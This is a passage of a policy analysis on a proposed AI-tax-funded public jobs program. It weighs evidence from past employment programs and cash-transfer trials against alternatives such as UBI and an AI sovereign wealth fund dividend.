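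Grants make more sense for care that no one currently pays for, such as visits to people on Medicaid waiting lists or to those who earn slightly too much to qualify. The county would have to keep these visits separate from its Medicaid work, since federal rules generally prevent it from charging the same cost to two federal programs.

### Permanent services and temporary money

The Act's tax rate, and so its funding, would rise and fall with unemployment. This suits child care particularly badly because demand for paid care moves in the opposite direction. Many parents who lose their jobs look after their children themselves, then need paid care again when they return to work.

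Older people's need for care doesn't fall when the economy recovers. If a grant ended during a recovery, the aides would probably find other work quickly, given the number of openings, but their clients could lose the care that lets them stay at home. Elder care is therefore best paid for with revenue from the starting tax rate. The extra revenue in a slump is better spent on temporary projects, such as fitting ramps and grab rails in older people's homes.

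### AI and robots in care

Current AI can do little of an aide's daily work. CareerFitter's *Home health aides and personal care aides* cites a 2023 study of how much language models could speed up different jobs, in which aides scored 0.08 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for the median occupation. CareerFitter itself estimates that about a third of an aide's tasks could be replaced within ten years, mostly record-keeping, administration and physical work that robots could do.

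*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives figures of 40% for home health aides and 25% for personal care aides. The gap is a reason to distrust both figures, because the two groups do much the same work, except that home health aides also do basic medical tasks and keep more records.

Low scores don't guarantee that care jobs are safe from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* says that its ratings do not predict job losses. The theoretical measures behind the ratings assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and most of the data concern language models. The ratings are therefore little use for judging the effect of a robot that could lift someone out of a bath, which would change the job far more than a chatbot that writes up the visit.

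Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more people, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots mostly helped with lifting or monitored residents at night. More capable robots could reduce the number of aides each home needs.

The projected growth in care jobs also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. If it advances much faster, the bureau's methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results", according to the technical note to its 2026 projections (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). AI has advanced much faster than the historical pace since 2023, though mostly in work done on a computer. A program that started hiring aides in 2029 would probably have useful work for them for years, but the new agency should check how much of that work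 machines have taken over before it renews long grants.

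## What past public employment programs achieved

A public employment program should raise total employment, produce useful work, and benefit its workers while the jobs last and preferably afterwards. It is easy to check that a grant paid for a job, but harder to check that the job added to total employment. Few programs have done well on all three goals, and some rules that helped with one made another harder to meet.

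### Funded jobs and additional jobs

Suppose the new agency pays for 100 jobs at $100,000 each, and the employers would have paid for 40 of them from their own budgets. Total employment rises by 60. The agency has spent $10 million, so each additional job has cost about $167,000, or 1.67 times the stated cost:

cost per additional job = cost per funded job ÷ (1 − share that would have existed anyway)

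The cost climbs steeply as that share grows. It is $125,000 if the share is 20%, $200,000 at 50% and $500,000 at 80%.

When fiscal substitution saves a county 40 salaries, the county will spend the money on something else or cut taxes, and either could create a few jobs. But the grant then becomes general aid to the county's budget, which Congress could provide without a new agency.

Displacement is a separate loss of jobs at other employers. If 10 of the 60 new posts go to aides from private agencies that cannot replace them, total employment rises by only 50, and each additional job costs $200,000. An evaluator who looked only at the county's payroll would detect the substitution but not the displacement. Jobs created when workers spend their new wages can offset some of these losses, especially in a slump, when shops have room to hire.

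### The New Deal WPA

Roosevelt's government set up the New Deal WPA in May 1935, and by February 1936 more than three million people were working for it, according to GG Archives' *The Works Program in Review* (1936). An earlier program, the Civil Works Administration, hired even faster. It began in November 1933 and employed up to four million people a week before it closed the following March. Both programs could hire quickly because the federal government ran them and local relief offices already had lists of people in need. Over 90% of workers in the wider Works Program, which included the New Deal WPA, came from the relief rolls.

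The New Deal WPA employed about 8.5 million people over eight years, according to its final report (WPA, 1946), but it never came close to employing everyone who needed work. At the start of 1939, near its peak, 3.25 million people were on work relief and another 6.25 million were unemployed, according to the Cato Institute, which is critical of the New Deal. Work relief reached about a third of the people without ordinary jobs. Reaching a third of today's 6.9 million unemployed would take 2.3 million jobs, nearly 50 times the 48,000 that the Act could fund in the $6 billion example.

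The pay was low, averaging $54.33 a month. Per hour, workers earned about half of what private contractors paid on government construction projects. In a survey of New Deal research, the economic historian Price Fishback (2018) compares work relief to modern unemployment benefits with a work requirement and contrasts it with public works programs, which paid full wages. The Act's jobs would be closer to ordinary public employment.

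The program excluded many jobless people. Local officials decided who was eligible by comparing each household's income with a standard budget, and the program generally took only one worker per family. This kept out most married women, and women held fewer than one in five of the jobs for most of the time the program ran. Congress barred noncitizens in 1939. In parts of the South, officials dropped Black workers from the program when planters wanted cheap labor for the harvest.

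The WPA's administrators came to regret the test of need. They concluded that people able and willing to work should not have to go on relief to get a public job, and that public jobs should pay customary wages. But the test also made each job more likely to add to total employment, because few people with other options would have gone through it. The Act would spare applicants the humiliation of the test, but it would also lose this advantage unless it limited who can apply in some other way.

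There is less doubt about the usefulness of the work. Workers built or improved 651,000 miles of roads and 125,110 buildings, and laid 16,100 miles of water mains. The program also employed jobless white-collar and professional workers in service projects, such as teaching literacy classes and staffing child-health centers. These projects are the closest precedent for employing office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Local sponsors paid more than a fifth of the cost of the program's projects, which suggests they valued the results. The administrators admitted to confusion and waste in the early years and blamed a lack of projects planned in advance.

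### Did the New Deal WPA reduce private employment?

Economic historians disagree about this. In *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market*, Neumann, Fishback and Kantor (2010) tracked monthly relief spending, private employment and private earnings in 44 cities from 1933 to 1939. They used a statistical model to predict each measure from recent values of all three, then estimated what happened after relief spending rose more than predicted.

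Until mid-1935, when the economy was just emerging from its lowest point, private employment and earnings rose after an increase in relief. From 1936, private earnings still rose after an increase in New Deal WPA spending, but private employment fell. This is likely because work relief felt more secure than private jobs, so employers had to offer more to attract workers and hired fewer of them. Private employers could lay workers off at any time, while 16% of people on work relief in February 1936 were still on it three years later, despite a rule meant to move people on after 18 months.

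Other studies found smaller effects or none. *Public Relief and Private Employment in the Great Depression* (Benjamin and Wallis, 1981) compared cities under an earlier relief program and concluded that the program had not reduced private employment. People did respond to the benefits, but by moving between unemployment with and without relief. This fits the later finding for the early New Deal. An unpublished study by the same two economists, which followed states from year to year, suggests that each relief job reduced private employment by about half a job.

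None of the 44 cities was in the South, and the only western ones were in California. Officials may also have raised relief spending where they expected layoffs, which would look the same in the data as relief reducing private employment. Rising earnings are some evidence against this, although average earnings can also rise when firms lay off their lowest-paid workers first.

If each New Deal WPA job did displace half a private job, 100 WPA jobs added 50 to total employment. Unemployment was then above 9%, not counting relief workers, and the WPA's hourly pay was about half of contractors' rates. The Act's jobs would offer market wages and better benefits than many private employers, so they would probably draw more people away from private jobs if the program began at 4% unemployment. The early New Deal is the better guide to the program's effects in a deep slump, and its results were much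 more encouraging.

### Public service jobs in the 1970s

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 (CETA) is a closer model for the bill's grants, because the federal government paid and state and local governments did most of the hiring. Under President Carter, the number of public service jobs more than doubled in about a year, to roughly 725,000 in 1978, when about six million people were unemployed. The program showed that grants can also create jobs quickly, at least when local governments can add workers to existing departments.

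Fiscal substitution, in which governments use federal money to fund jobs they would have paid for anyway, became the main controversy. In 1977 the economists George Johnson and James Tomola used national figures on state and local employment to estimate how many of the jobs were new. They found little substitution in the first few months, but it approached 100% after about a year and a half. Richard Nathan's team at the Brookings Institution placed researchers in about 40 areas to judge what each local government would have done without the money, and found substitution of roughly a fifth.

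Both methods have weaknesses. CETA workers were a small share of all state and local employees, so a slight change in the statistical model could move the national estimate a long way. The field researchers had to rely partly on what local officials told them, and officials had good reason not to admit to substitution. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but that leaves a very wide range for the $6 billion example:

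| Rate of substitution | Additional jobs out of 48,000 | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the field study) | 38,400 | $125,000 |
| 40% | 28,800 | $167,000 |
| 70% | 14,400 | $333,000 |
| 100% (the national estimate) | 0 | – |

Congress tightened the rules in 1976 and again in 1978. It reserved most new jobs for poor people who had been out of work for a long time, put many of them in separate projects lasting up to a year, and limited pay and how long a worker could stay. These were sensible ways to reduce substitution, in which a city uses a federal grant to pay someone it would have employed anyway, such as an experienced firefighter. A city cannot easily replace that firefighter with a low-paid, temporary worker who has been unemployed for months.

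The same rules made the workers less useful to the cities, so mayors lost interest in the program. Meanwhile, newspapers reported patronage and waste. The number of jobs had fallen to roughly 300,000 by the time Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, and Congress eliminated the rest that year. The job training law that replaced CETA in 1982 barred public service employment.

The new agency would face the same tradeoff between creating additional jobs and creating useful ones. PRIA's summary mentions no ban on replacing existing staff, and the Act's priority for permanent full-time jobs would make it more like early CETA than the later version. Funding work that a county does not yet do, such as visits to people on a waiting list for home care, would reduce substitution without requiring the county to hire workers it does not want.

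### Trials of temporary jobs in the United States

Randomized trials give the best evidence on what a subsidized job does for the person who gets it. Researchers use a lottery to decide which eligible applicants are offered a job, so any later difference between the two groups should come from the offer.

The National Supported Work Demonstration enrolled about 6,600 people in the late 1970s. Participants worked in small crews with close supervision for a year or more. The program raised the later employment and earnings of women who had long been on welfare, but did little for the later employment of young school dropouts or people who had been in prison.

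In 2004 and 2005, the Center for Employment Opportunities in New York took part in a trial with nearly 1,000 people recently released from prison. Those assigned to the program could start on a work crew almost at once, and their employment rose sharply. Most of the gain disappeared within a year as the temporary jobs ended. But they were less likely to return to prison, especially if they joined soon after their release.

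More recent American trials also give mixed results. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) cites a 2020 review by Cummings and Bloom that found some evidence that subsidized jobs raise employment after the subsidy ends, mainly for the most disadvantaged participants. This is probably because people with good prospects tend to find work without help. The trials therefore may not be a good guide to what the Act would do for a laid-off accountant, who already has a work history and needs a job opening more than a first reference.

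These trials are a poor measure of how many jobs a program adds. If a participant takes a vacancy that someone outside the trial would have filled, the trial records a gain even though total employment has not changed.

### The UK Future Jobs Fund

Britain's Future Jobs Fund began in October 2009, during the recession after the financial crisis. It paid councils, charities and other employers up to £6,500 for each six-month job of at least 25 hours a week, mostly for people aged 18 to 24 who had been on unemployment benefits for months. Employers had to show that the job was new and would benefit the community. The fund created about 105,000 jobs before a new government closed it.

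The Department for Work and Pensions compared participants with similar young people who had not taken part. Two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in an unsubsidized job. The department estimated a net cost to the government of about £3,100 per participant and a net benefit to society of about £7,750, which includes the value of the work to employers.

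Participants were not randomly assigned, so they may already have been more motivated than the comparison group, and the department had to assume how much of the work was additional. Still, 11 points is a large effect. It is also one of the more relevant results for the Act, because the evidence of harm from AI so far is clearest for young people trying to start a career. The fund's jobs were short, so participants had to look for other work as they ended, whereas a permanent post gives a graduate more security but less reason to move on.

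### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Marienthal, part of the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl, is famous for a 1930s study of what happened to its people when the local factory closed. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. After about eight weeks of training and counseling, participants could take a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or work for a new social enterprise, whose work included gardening, renovation, carpentry and child care. Anyone could turn the job down without losing benefits, but everyone who was offered one after the training accepted.

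Kasy and Lehner helped design the pilot so that they could measure its effects. They sorted the first 62 participants into pairs with similar ages, education, health and work histories, and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They also compared the town with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of similar towns whose unemployment had followed the same path over the previous ten years, and tracked long-term unemployed people in three of those towns.

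Two months after the early group was due to start work, its average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. The early group also reported higher well-being, more activity and more recognition. The survey found no clear effect on anxiety, depression or physical health, but only about 20 people in each group completed it, so the study could have missed moderate effects. A year later, when everyone had been able to start, another survey still found higher incomes, well-being and social status than in the other towns, but only 30% of the people contacted in those towns took part.

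Over the whole pilot, participants spent far more time in work than their counterparts elsewhere:

| Average days per person | Marienthal participants | Similar people in other towns |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidized job | 556 | 38 |
| Ordinary job | 198 | 169 |
| Self-employment | 17 | 8 |
| Registered unemployed | 275 | 717 |
| Outside the labor force | 201 | 314 |

People in the other towns worked 17% of the time, so nearly all of the guaranteed jobs were additional for the participants. Ordinary employment also rose a little, but more than 90% of the total gain in employment came from subsidized jobs.

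Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points compared with the synthetic control, and total unemployment fell by about one point. Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the program had pushed other people out of work. However, the evidence on total unemployment is weak, because about 30% of the comparison towns did equally well without a program. The study could probably have detected a loss of one ordinary job for every guaranteed job, but not a loss of one for every four.

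The pilot's net cost was less than its €7.4 million budget because participants claimed fewer benefits. Each month, the government spent €731 more per person on employment programs than in the other towns but €489 less on benefits, which offset two-thirds of the extra cost. The Act would save much less on benefits. Most American states stop paying unemployment benefits after 26 weeks, so someone out of work for a year usually receives none.

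Marienthal shows that a job guarantee can nearly eliminate long-term unemployment in one small town and improve people's lives while they are in the jobs, but not that a national agency could do the same for hundreds of thousands of people. The social enterprise fitted jobs to each person's health and family duties and offered part-time work to people who needed it. The Act's 30-hour minimum would often rule out such part-time work.

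### Private wages and jobs in India

India's rural employment guarantee entitled each rural household to 100 days of paid work a year, mostly manual labor on local public works. Workers were often paid late or not in full. When the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced a more reliable payment system, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar arranged for 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, to adopt it in random order. This let them measure effects on entire local economies, which they could not have done by randomizing individual workers.

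In the final version of the study, published in 2023, the reform raised the earnings of households registered with the program by 14%. Only about a seventh of the income gain came from the program. The rest came from other work, as private wages and employment both rose. Workers with a dependable alternative could turn down low-paid farm work, so landowners had to pay more.

In the later New Deal, private wages rose but private employment fell. One possible explanation for the difference from India is that a few large landowners did much of the hiring in many Indian villages. Such employers can hold wages down by hiring fewer people than they could profitably use. When workers gain another option, these employers have to pay more anyway, so they no longer save money by leaving jobs unfilled. Consistent with this, employment rose more in villages where a few people owned most of the land.

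Medicaid's rates limit what many American home care agencies can charge, so if the Act's jobs pushed up wages, some agencies would have to cut staff or visits. The results from India are more relevant to towns where one hospital or warehouse does most of the hiring.

### Work after the program ends

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies of programs for unemployed people, including training, job search help and subsidized work. Public employment programs were among the least effective at getting people into work afterwards. On average, they lowered participants' employment rate by 3.6 percentage points in the first year after the program and by 1.1 points in the second, then raised it by 0.8 points after that. About three in ten of the estimates for public employment programs were positive and statistically significant.

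A public job can leave someone with less time to look for other work, and may not teach skills that private employers want. Another possible explanation is that governments give public jobs to people they have failed to place elsewhere. The original studies tried to adjust for this, but none of the 76 estimates for public employment came from a randomized trial. The averages are also based on only 14, 12 and 6 estimates, so a few unusual programs could change them. The averages are still a good reason to doubt that the Act's jobs would routinely lead to private ones.

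Public employment programs might work better in recessions. Across all types of programs, Card and colleagues found larger effects then, particularly when people joined during a slump and left during a recovery. This finding applies more to the Future Jobs Fund than to a program that hires at 4% unemployment. But the pattern depends heavily on German programs from the early 2000s, and people who join in a recession may be easier to employ.

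### If there is no ordinary job to return to

Later employment is the right measure of a public jobs program when the jobs are meant to lead to other work. If AI eliminates office jobs while hospitals are hiring, a laid-off clerk who spends three years in a grant-funded job could miss the chance to move into health care. The program would then have done harm, even if the clerk enjoyed the work.

Later employment is a poor measure if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. People who did not get a public job would then have little work either, so even an excellent program would show almost no effect on later employment. Kasy and Lehner had a similar reason for judging Marienthal mainly by participants' lives during the program. Its managers encouraged people to take ordinary jobs but did not expect most of them to find one.

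The usefulness of the work matters more in a permanent program than in a short one, because a permanent program would have to be worth its cost every year. A home care aide under the Act would cost about $72,000. If the visits were worth $50,000 to clients and their families, the gains to the aide, such as income, a daily routine and contact with other people, would have to be worth the other $22,000. If the visits were worth only $20,000, those gains would have to be worth $52,000, which is much harder to believe.

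Defenders of any program with poor results could say that participants had no ordinary jobs to return to. Evaluators can check this by looking at similar people who did not take part. Low employment in the towns near Marienthal supports the explanation for people who had already been out of work for a long time. It does not hold for most Americans laid off in 2026, because unemployment is 4% and most of them find another job. For now, later employment is a fair test of the Act's jobs. It should count for less only if employment among similar people without grant-funded jobs falls and stays low.

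A lasting fall in demand would also change which jobs count as additional. More people would be looking for work, so other employers would be less likely to lose staff they could not replace. Local tax revenue might also fall, leading counties to cut staff. A grant that prevented an aide's layoff would add a job even though the county hired no one new. A ban on replacing existing staff should allow for this if the county can show it was about to cut the post.

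### What to measure in the first two years

The new agency could learn a lot from two years of grants if it began collecting data before the first award. It would need staffing and spending data for the previous three years from every applicant, including those that did not win grants. It should also require large employers to fill jobs by lottery when more qualified people apply than there are openings. The thresholds below are judgments, but an evaluator could defend them.

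| Measure | Source | Result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| Posts filled | Payrolls six months after each award | Fewer than two-thirds |
| Workers' previous employment | State wage records | More than half had a job just before |
| Additional jobs at the employer | Staffing of narrow winners and narrow losers after two years | Fewer than 50 per 100 funded jobs |
| Jobs at other local employers | County employment in the same field | Losses that cancel most of the employer's gain |
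| Useful work | Independent inspections and client surveys | Many clients or residents see no benefit |
| Gains to workers | Income and well-being of lottery winners and losers | No clear gain after a year |

If fewer than 50 of every 100 funded jobs were additional, each additional job would cost more than $200,000. The measurement should wait until the end of the second year because substitution can take time to appear. In Johnson and Tomola's estimates, CETA looked effective after a few months but useless a year later.

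The new agency should also set a standard for the cost of the work itself. If an aide provides 30 hours of visits a week, $72,000 a year comes to about $46 per hour of care. Some of that pays for better benefits than most aides have now, so the agency should decide in advance how much extra it is willing to pay to provide a good job.

Comparing lottery winners with losers would show how much difference the jobs made to the people who got them. If 80 of every 100 losers found similar work within a year, most of the winners probably would have too, and the program would be doing little for them. With 1,000 winners and 1,000 losers, an evaluator could reliably detect an employment difference of about six percentage points. Two years is too short to judge what happens after a permanent job ends, but the new agency could follow both groups in wage records for a decade at little cost.

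Poor results at 4% unemployment would be a good reason to keep the program small until a slump. They would not prove that it would fail in one, because fewer people would then find work without it. The new agency should publish its thresholds before it makes the first awards, so that supporters and critics can't choose a standard after seeing the results.

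## Public jobs compared with cash payments

A jobs program that passed all of those tests could still be a poor use of the money if the same people would have been better off with cash. Cash is quicker to pay out and leaves people free to decide how to spend their time. But cash payments don't produce public work such as school repairs, and they may do less for someone who wants to work.

### Who would get the money

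A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment to everyone, regardless of work or need. A common figure in American proposals is $1,000 a month for each adult.

An AI dividend is an equal share of the wealth that AI creates, so its size depends on how well AI companies do. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the leading version, S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, would instead direct a "digital dividend" to people with low and middle incomes, according to the university's Ford School.

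Targeted cash payments go only to people in a particular situation. Unemployment insurance, for example, replaces part of a laid-off worker's wages for a limited time. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Litan, proposes transition insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. A decade ago, Litan argued for wage insurance, which tops up the earnings of laid-off workers who take a lower-paid job (Brookings, 2016). If it covered half the loss, a clerk whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year.

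| | Laid off from a $60,000 job | Still earning $60,000 | Too ill to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI of $1,000 a month | $12,000 a year | $12,000 a year | $12,000 a year |
| S. 4825 dividend | About $1,000 a year | About $1,000 a year | About $1,000 a year |
| Unemployment benefits | Roughly $500 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wage insurance | A supplement after taking a lower-paid job | Nothing | Nothing |
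| The Act's grants | A chance to compete for a job | The same chance | Nothing |

Someone too ill to work gains from a UBI only if it is added to existing support. The average federal disability benefit is roughly $1,600 a month, so replacing it with a $1,000 UBI would leave this person worse off.

There is some good evidence for wage insurance. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied a federal program that offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to imports. They compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the economists estimate that the program paid for itself. But wage insurance helps only if jobs are available.

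### The same money as cash or jobs

The $6 billion example would pay for about 60,000 jobs if none of the money went to training. The same amount split equally among some 270 million adults would give each $22 a year.

| Use of $6 billion a year | People reached | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 270 million | $22 |
| Everyone unemployed at a given time | 6.9 million | $870 |
| The long-term unemployed | 2 million | $3,000 |
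| 26 extra weeks of benefits at $500 a week | 460,000 | $13,000 |
| Public jobs | 60,000 | A job costing $100,000 |

Targeting works better than a UBI here because most adults have not lost a job, and $22 is too little to help those who have. The comparison is a bit unfair to UBI, since hardly anyone would try to fund one with a 3% tax on AI. But a UBI of $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government now spends. Even if AI spending reached the optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in 2027, a 100% tax on it would cover less than half of that cost.

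That gross figure overstates the burden. If the 163 million people with jobs paid an average of $12,000 more in tax, they would break even as a group, and the net cost would be the roughly $1.3 trillion paid to everyone else. The extra taxes would still reduce the reward for working.

The table also leaves out the value of what the jobs produce. A home care aide's $72,000 job would cost $46,000 more than a year of benefits at $500 a week, so the aide's visits and other gains from working would have to be worth at least $46,000 to justify the extra spending. This assumes the aide would otherwise have been out of work all year. If the aide would have found another job after three months, the benefits would have cost only $6,500, and the visits and other gains would have to be worth about $65,500.

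### How much an AI dividend could pay

S. 4825 would raise far more money than the Act. It would take half the shares of every AI company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales and put them into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, values the fund at $7 trillion. The bill would pay out 5% of the fund's value each year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for everyone in the country, including children. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill also allows some of the money to go to education, health care and housing. Any such spending would make the payments smaller.

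At $100,000 per job, $350 billion would pay for 3.5 million jobs, enough for half of the people now unemployed. Someone who supports the jobs in Rep. Greg Casar's bill but thinks the AI tax is too small could therefore propose funding them from Sanders's shares instead.

The $350 billion is much less certain than it looks. OpenAI is losing money, and most of the value of AI companies comes from profits that investors expect later, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay most of the dividend. Selling 5% of its remaining shares each year would leave it with about 60% of its original shares after ten years. The payments would stay level only if share prices rose by about 5% a year, and investors might value the companies less once the government had taken half the stock. According to the summary, the companies would bear any losses, but the dividend would shrink too.

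On the other hand, the dividend would grow if AI companies became hugely profitable by replacing workers, so it would be a kind of insurance against that outcome. The public would also get voting power in the companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a commission that would use the shares to block company decisions it considered harmful.

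### The case for jobs

Casar called a small UBI for everyone "dystopic" in a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. He objects mainly to the unemployment that would come with it. In September, he said that a little money for everyone and shorter hours could be good, but that 10% or 20% unemployment "just so these guys can be super rich" would not be, according to Common Dreams (2026).

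Former White House economic adviser Gene Sperling makes a fuller case in *On AI* (2026), arguing that full employment should be the goal of policy if AI causes major job losses. He and Casar rely on much the same four premises.

**People want to work.** Sperling recalls that Franklin Roosevelt chose work relief even though his aides told him checks would be cheaper. Americans still seem to prefer jobs. In a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, 54% favored dealing with unemployment from AI by "creating good-paying jobs" and 17% favored direct income support. The poll did not cover jobs as home care aides at $36,000 a year, which are closer to what the Act could offer. People who want to work may also want cash while they look for the right job.

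**Work gives people more than income.** Sperling points to the damage that long-term unemployment does to health and marriages, but unemployed people also lose their income, so this doesn't isolate the effect of work itself. He also cites evidence that young men in the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal program, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives, but they may have benefited just as much from the same money in cash. In a refugee camp in Bangladesh, the economists Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra randomly assigned 745 people to paid work, the same amount of cash without work, or neither. The work raised well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. The refugees had very little else to do, so the effect could be smaller for an American with other commitments. Still, the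 experiment is more direct evidence that work itself benefits people than anything in the New Deal record.

Some of the harm of unemployment may come from being out of work when everyone else has a job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they were no more likely to be working than before. If the comparison with others does cause harm, sharing out the work matters as much as creating more of it. The economist Alex Tabarrok notes that 40% unemployment and a three-day week cut total work by the same amount. He proposes an AI dividend and more holidays, according to Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026). That would work badly for a clerk whose occupation had disappeared, though it would work well for people whose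 hours all fell together.

**Useful work is going undone** in elder care and school repair, which is a reason to pay for those services whether or not anyone is unemployed. The work also doesn't have to be a public job. With enough cash, a family could hire an aide, or a daughter could work fewer hours to look after her father. Sperling himself wants to treat extensive unpaid care as a contribution that deserves tax relief and pay, and paying the daughter for that care would be very close to targeted cash.

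Casar says Silicon Valley wants to hand out a little UBI to make mass unemployment "more tolerable". This may be a fair account of some executives' motives, but it is a weak basis for predicting that governments would accept mass unemployment if they paid people cash. Denmark pays laid-off workers benefits for up to two years and spends heavily on helping them find work, and a larger share of working-age people have jobs there than in the United States. Unemployment benefits give a government a financial reason to help people find work, because it saves money when they do. A UBI would cost the same however many people were out of work, so Casar's worry applies more to a UBI than to unemployment benefits.

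Sperling also argues that equal payments would crowd out spending on jobs. In his longer essay, *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* in Democracy Journal, he objects to using up the revenue from AI on people regardless of need and proposes putting much of it into job creation. A $3.2 trillion UBI would almost certainly crowd out that spending, but a few extra months of unemployment benefits would do so much less.

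His argument about wages is stronger. When jobs are plentiful, employers have to compete for workers, which raises pay even for people who never use a public program. A large UBI would also help workers turn down a bad job, but $1,000 a year would not.

### The case for cash

Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy analyst, argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026) that AI does not call for a new kind of policy. Market economies pay people for working or for owning things, but at any given time many people can do little of either because they are children, old, ill or looking after someone. In the US, 163 million people have jobs, less than half the population, and people go from having a job to being jobless more than 60 million times a year. Bruenig thinks countries already know how to look after people without work, and that technology makes this easier by making a country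 richer.

Bruenig would use taxes to fund generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, child care, education and health care, which is quite different from sending everyone the same check. The best argument against relying on jobs alone is that some people cannot work. Even if the Act worked perfectly, a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis could not earn its wages, although an aide hired under it might help her. But Bruenig's welfare state would require much higher taxes than Americans now pay, and the difficulty of passing them is a large part of why the country does not have one.

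He also doubts that a few AI companies will capture much of the national income, because customers can easily switch to competing models, many of them free to download. If he is right, ordinary taxes would be a safer source of money than the AI tax or Sanders's dividend, both of which depend on AI companies doing well.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the AI business xAI, wants to go much further than Bruenig. The summary of S. 4825 quotes him calling for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best response to unemployment from AI. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) is more cautious. It supports trying to stay at full employment because there is dignity in work, but adds that people "are more than their jobs" and may one day work far less.

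Sending cash also takes far less organization than creating 60,000 jobs. In 2020 the Treasury began depositing $1,200 payments about three weeks after Congress approved them. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects that a permanent UBI would need new infrastructure and contentious decisions about who qualifies. The budget is the bigger obstacle. The 2020 payments suggest that the infrastructure mostly exists, although the Treasury struggled to find people who did not file tax returns.

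Cash lets people choose how to use their time. A laid-off accountant could spend four months looking for another accounting job, move to a city with more vacancies, or nurse a dying parent. A 30-hour-a-week job as an aide would leave less time for any of these. Some people would choose badly, but a grant reviewer in Washington is unlikely to choose better for them.

The usual objection to cash payments is that some people would stop working. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research group at Stanford, argues that with a large UBI, the country would lose everything those people would have produced. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* replies that this loss matters less as automation makes human labor less valuable. Both are right under different conditions. With unemployment at 4%, the country loses valuable work when a nurse or an electrician quits. If machines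 did most jobs well, paying someone $36,000 for work a machine could do for $5,000 would make little sense, and cash would be the better way to share the gains.

### What cash trials have found

| Program | Payment | Who got it | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | $1,000 a month | 1,000 low-income adults | Employment 2 points lower, 1.3 fewer hours a week |
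| Finland, 2017–2018 | €560 a month | 2,000 unemployed people | About 6 more days of work in the second year |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | €1,200 a month | 122 people living alone | No clear change in hours |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | Nearly all residents | No change in employment, more part-time work |

The OpenResearch trial provides the best American evidence. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, chose the recipients by lottery and paid 2,000 other people $50 a month for comparison. In a 2024 working paper, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that recipients earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. The $12,000 a year they received far exceeded that difference. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure and did not end up in better jobs. Their stress and mental health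 improved in the first year, but the improvements then faded. The well-being gains in the Marienthal job guarantee were still present after about a year, but that is too soon to know whether they would have lasted longer.

Finland's government chose its 2,000 recipients at random from people on basic unemployment benefits. The €560 payment replaced a benefit of about the same size, but recipients did not have to look for work and could keep the money if they found a job. The experiment therefore tested looser conditions more than extra income. The payments had no clear effect on employment in the first year. Recipients worked six more days than the comparison group in the second year, but this gain is hard to interpret because the government tightened its benefit rules that year, which affected more of the comparison group. Recipients reported higher life satisfaction, but fewer than a third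 of them answered the survey.

In the German results, which came out in 2025, the recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, saved much of the money and were more satisfied with their lives than a comparison group of about 1,600. With only 122 recipients, the study could have been too small to detect a modest fall in hours. Baby's First Years, another trial with results from 2025, paid 400 low-income American mothers $333 a month and 600 others $20. There was no clear difference in their children's development at age four.

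Alaska's dividend, paid from a fund built on oil revenue, was $1,000 per person in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a synthetic control built from other states, the method used in Marienthal. The share of people with jobs did not fall, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that residents spent the money locally, which created jobs that offset any reduction in work. Alaska's dividend is the closest precedent for Sanders's, which would start at about the same amount.

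Modest cash payments do not make most people stop working. Larger ones probably reduce work a little, at least among people with low incomes.

### Why small trials say little about a shortage of jobs

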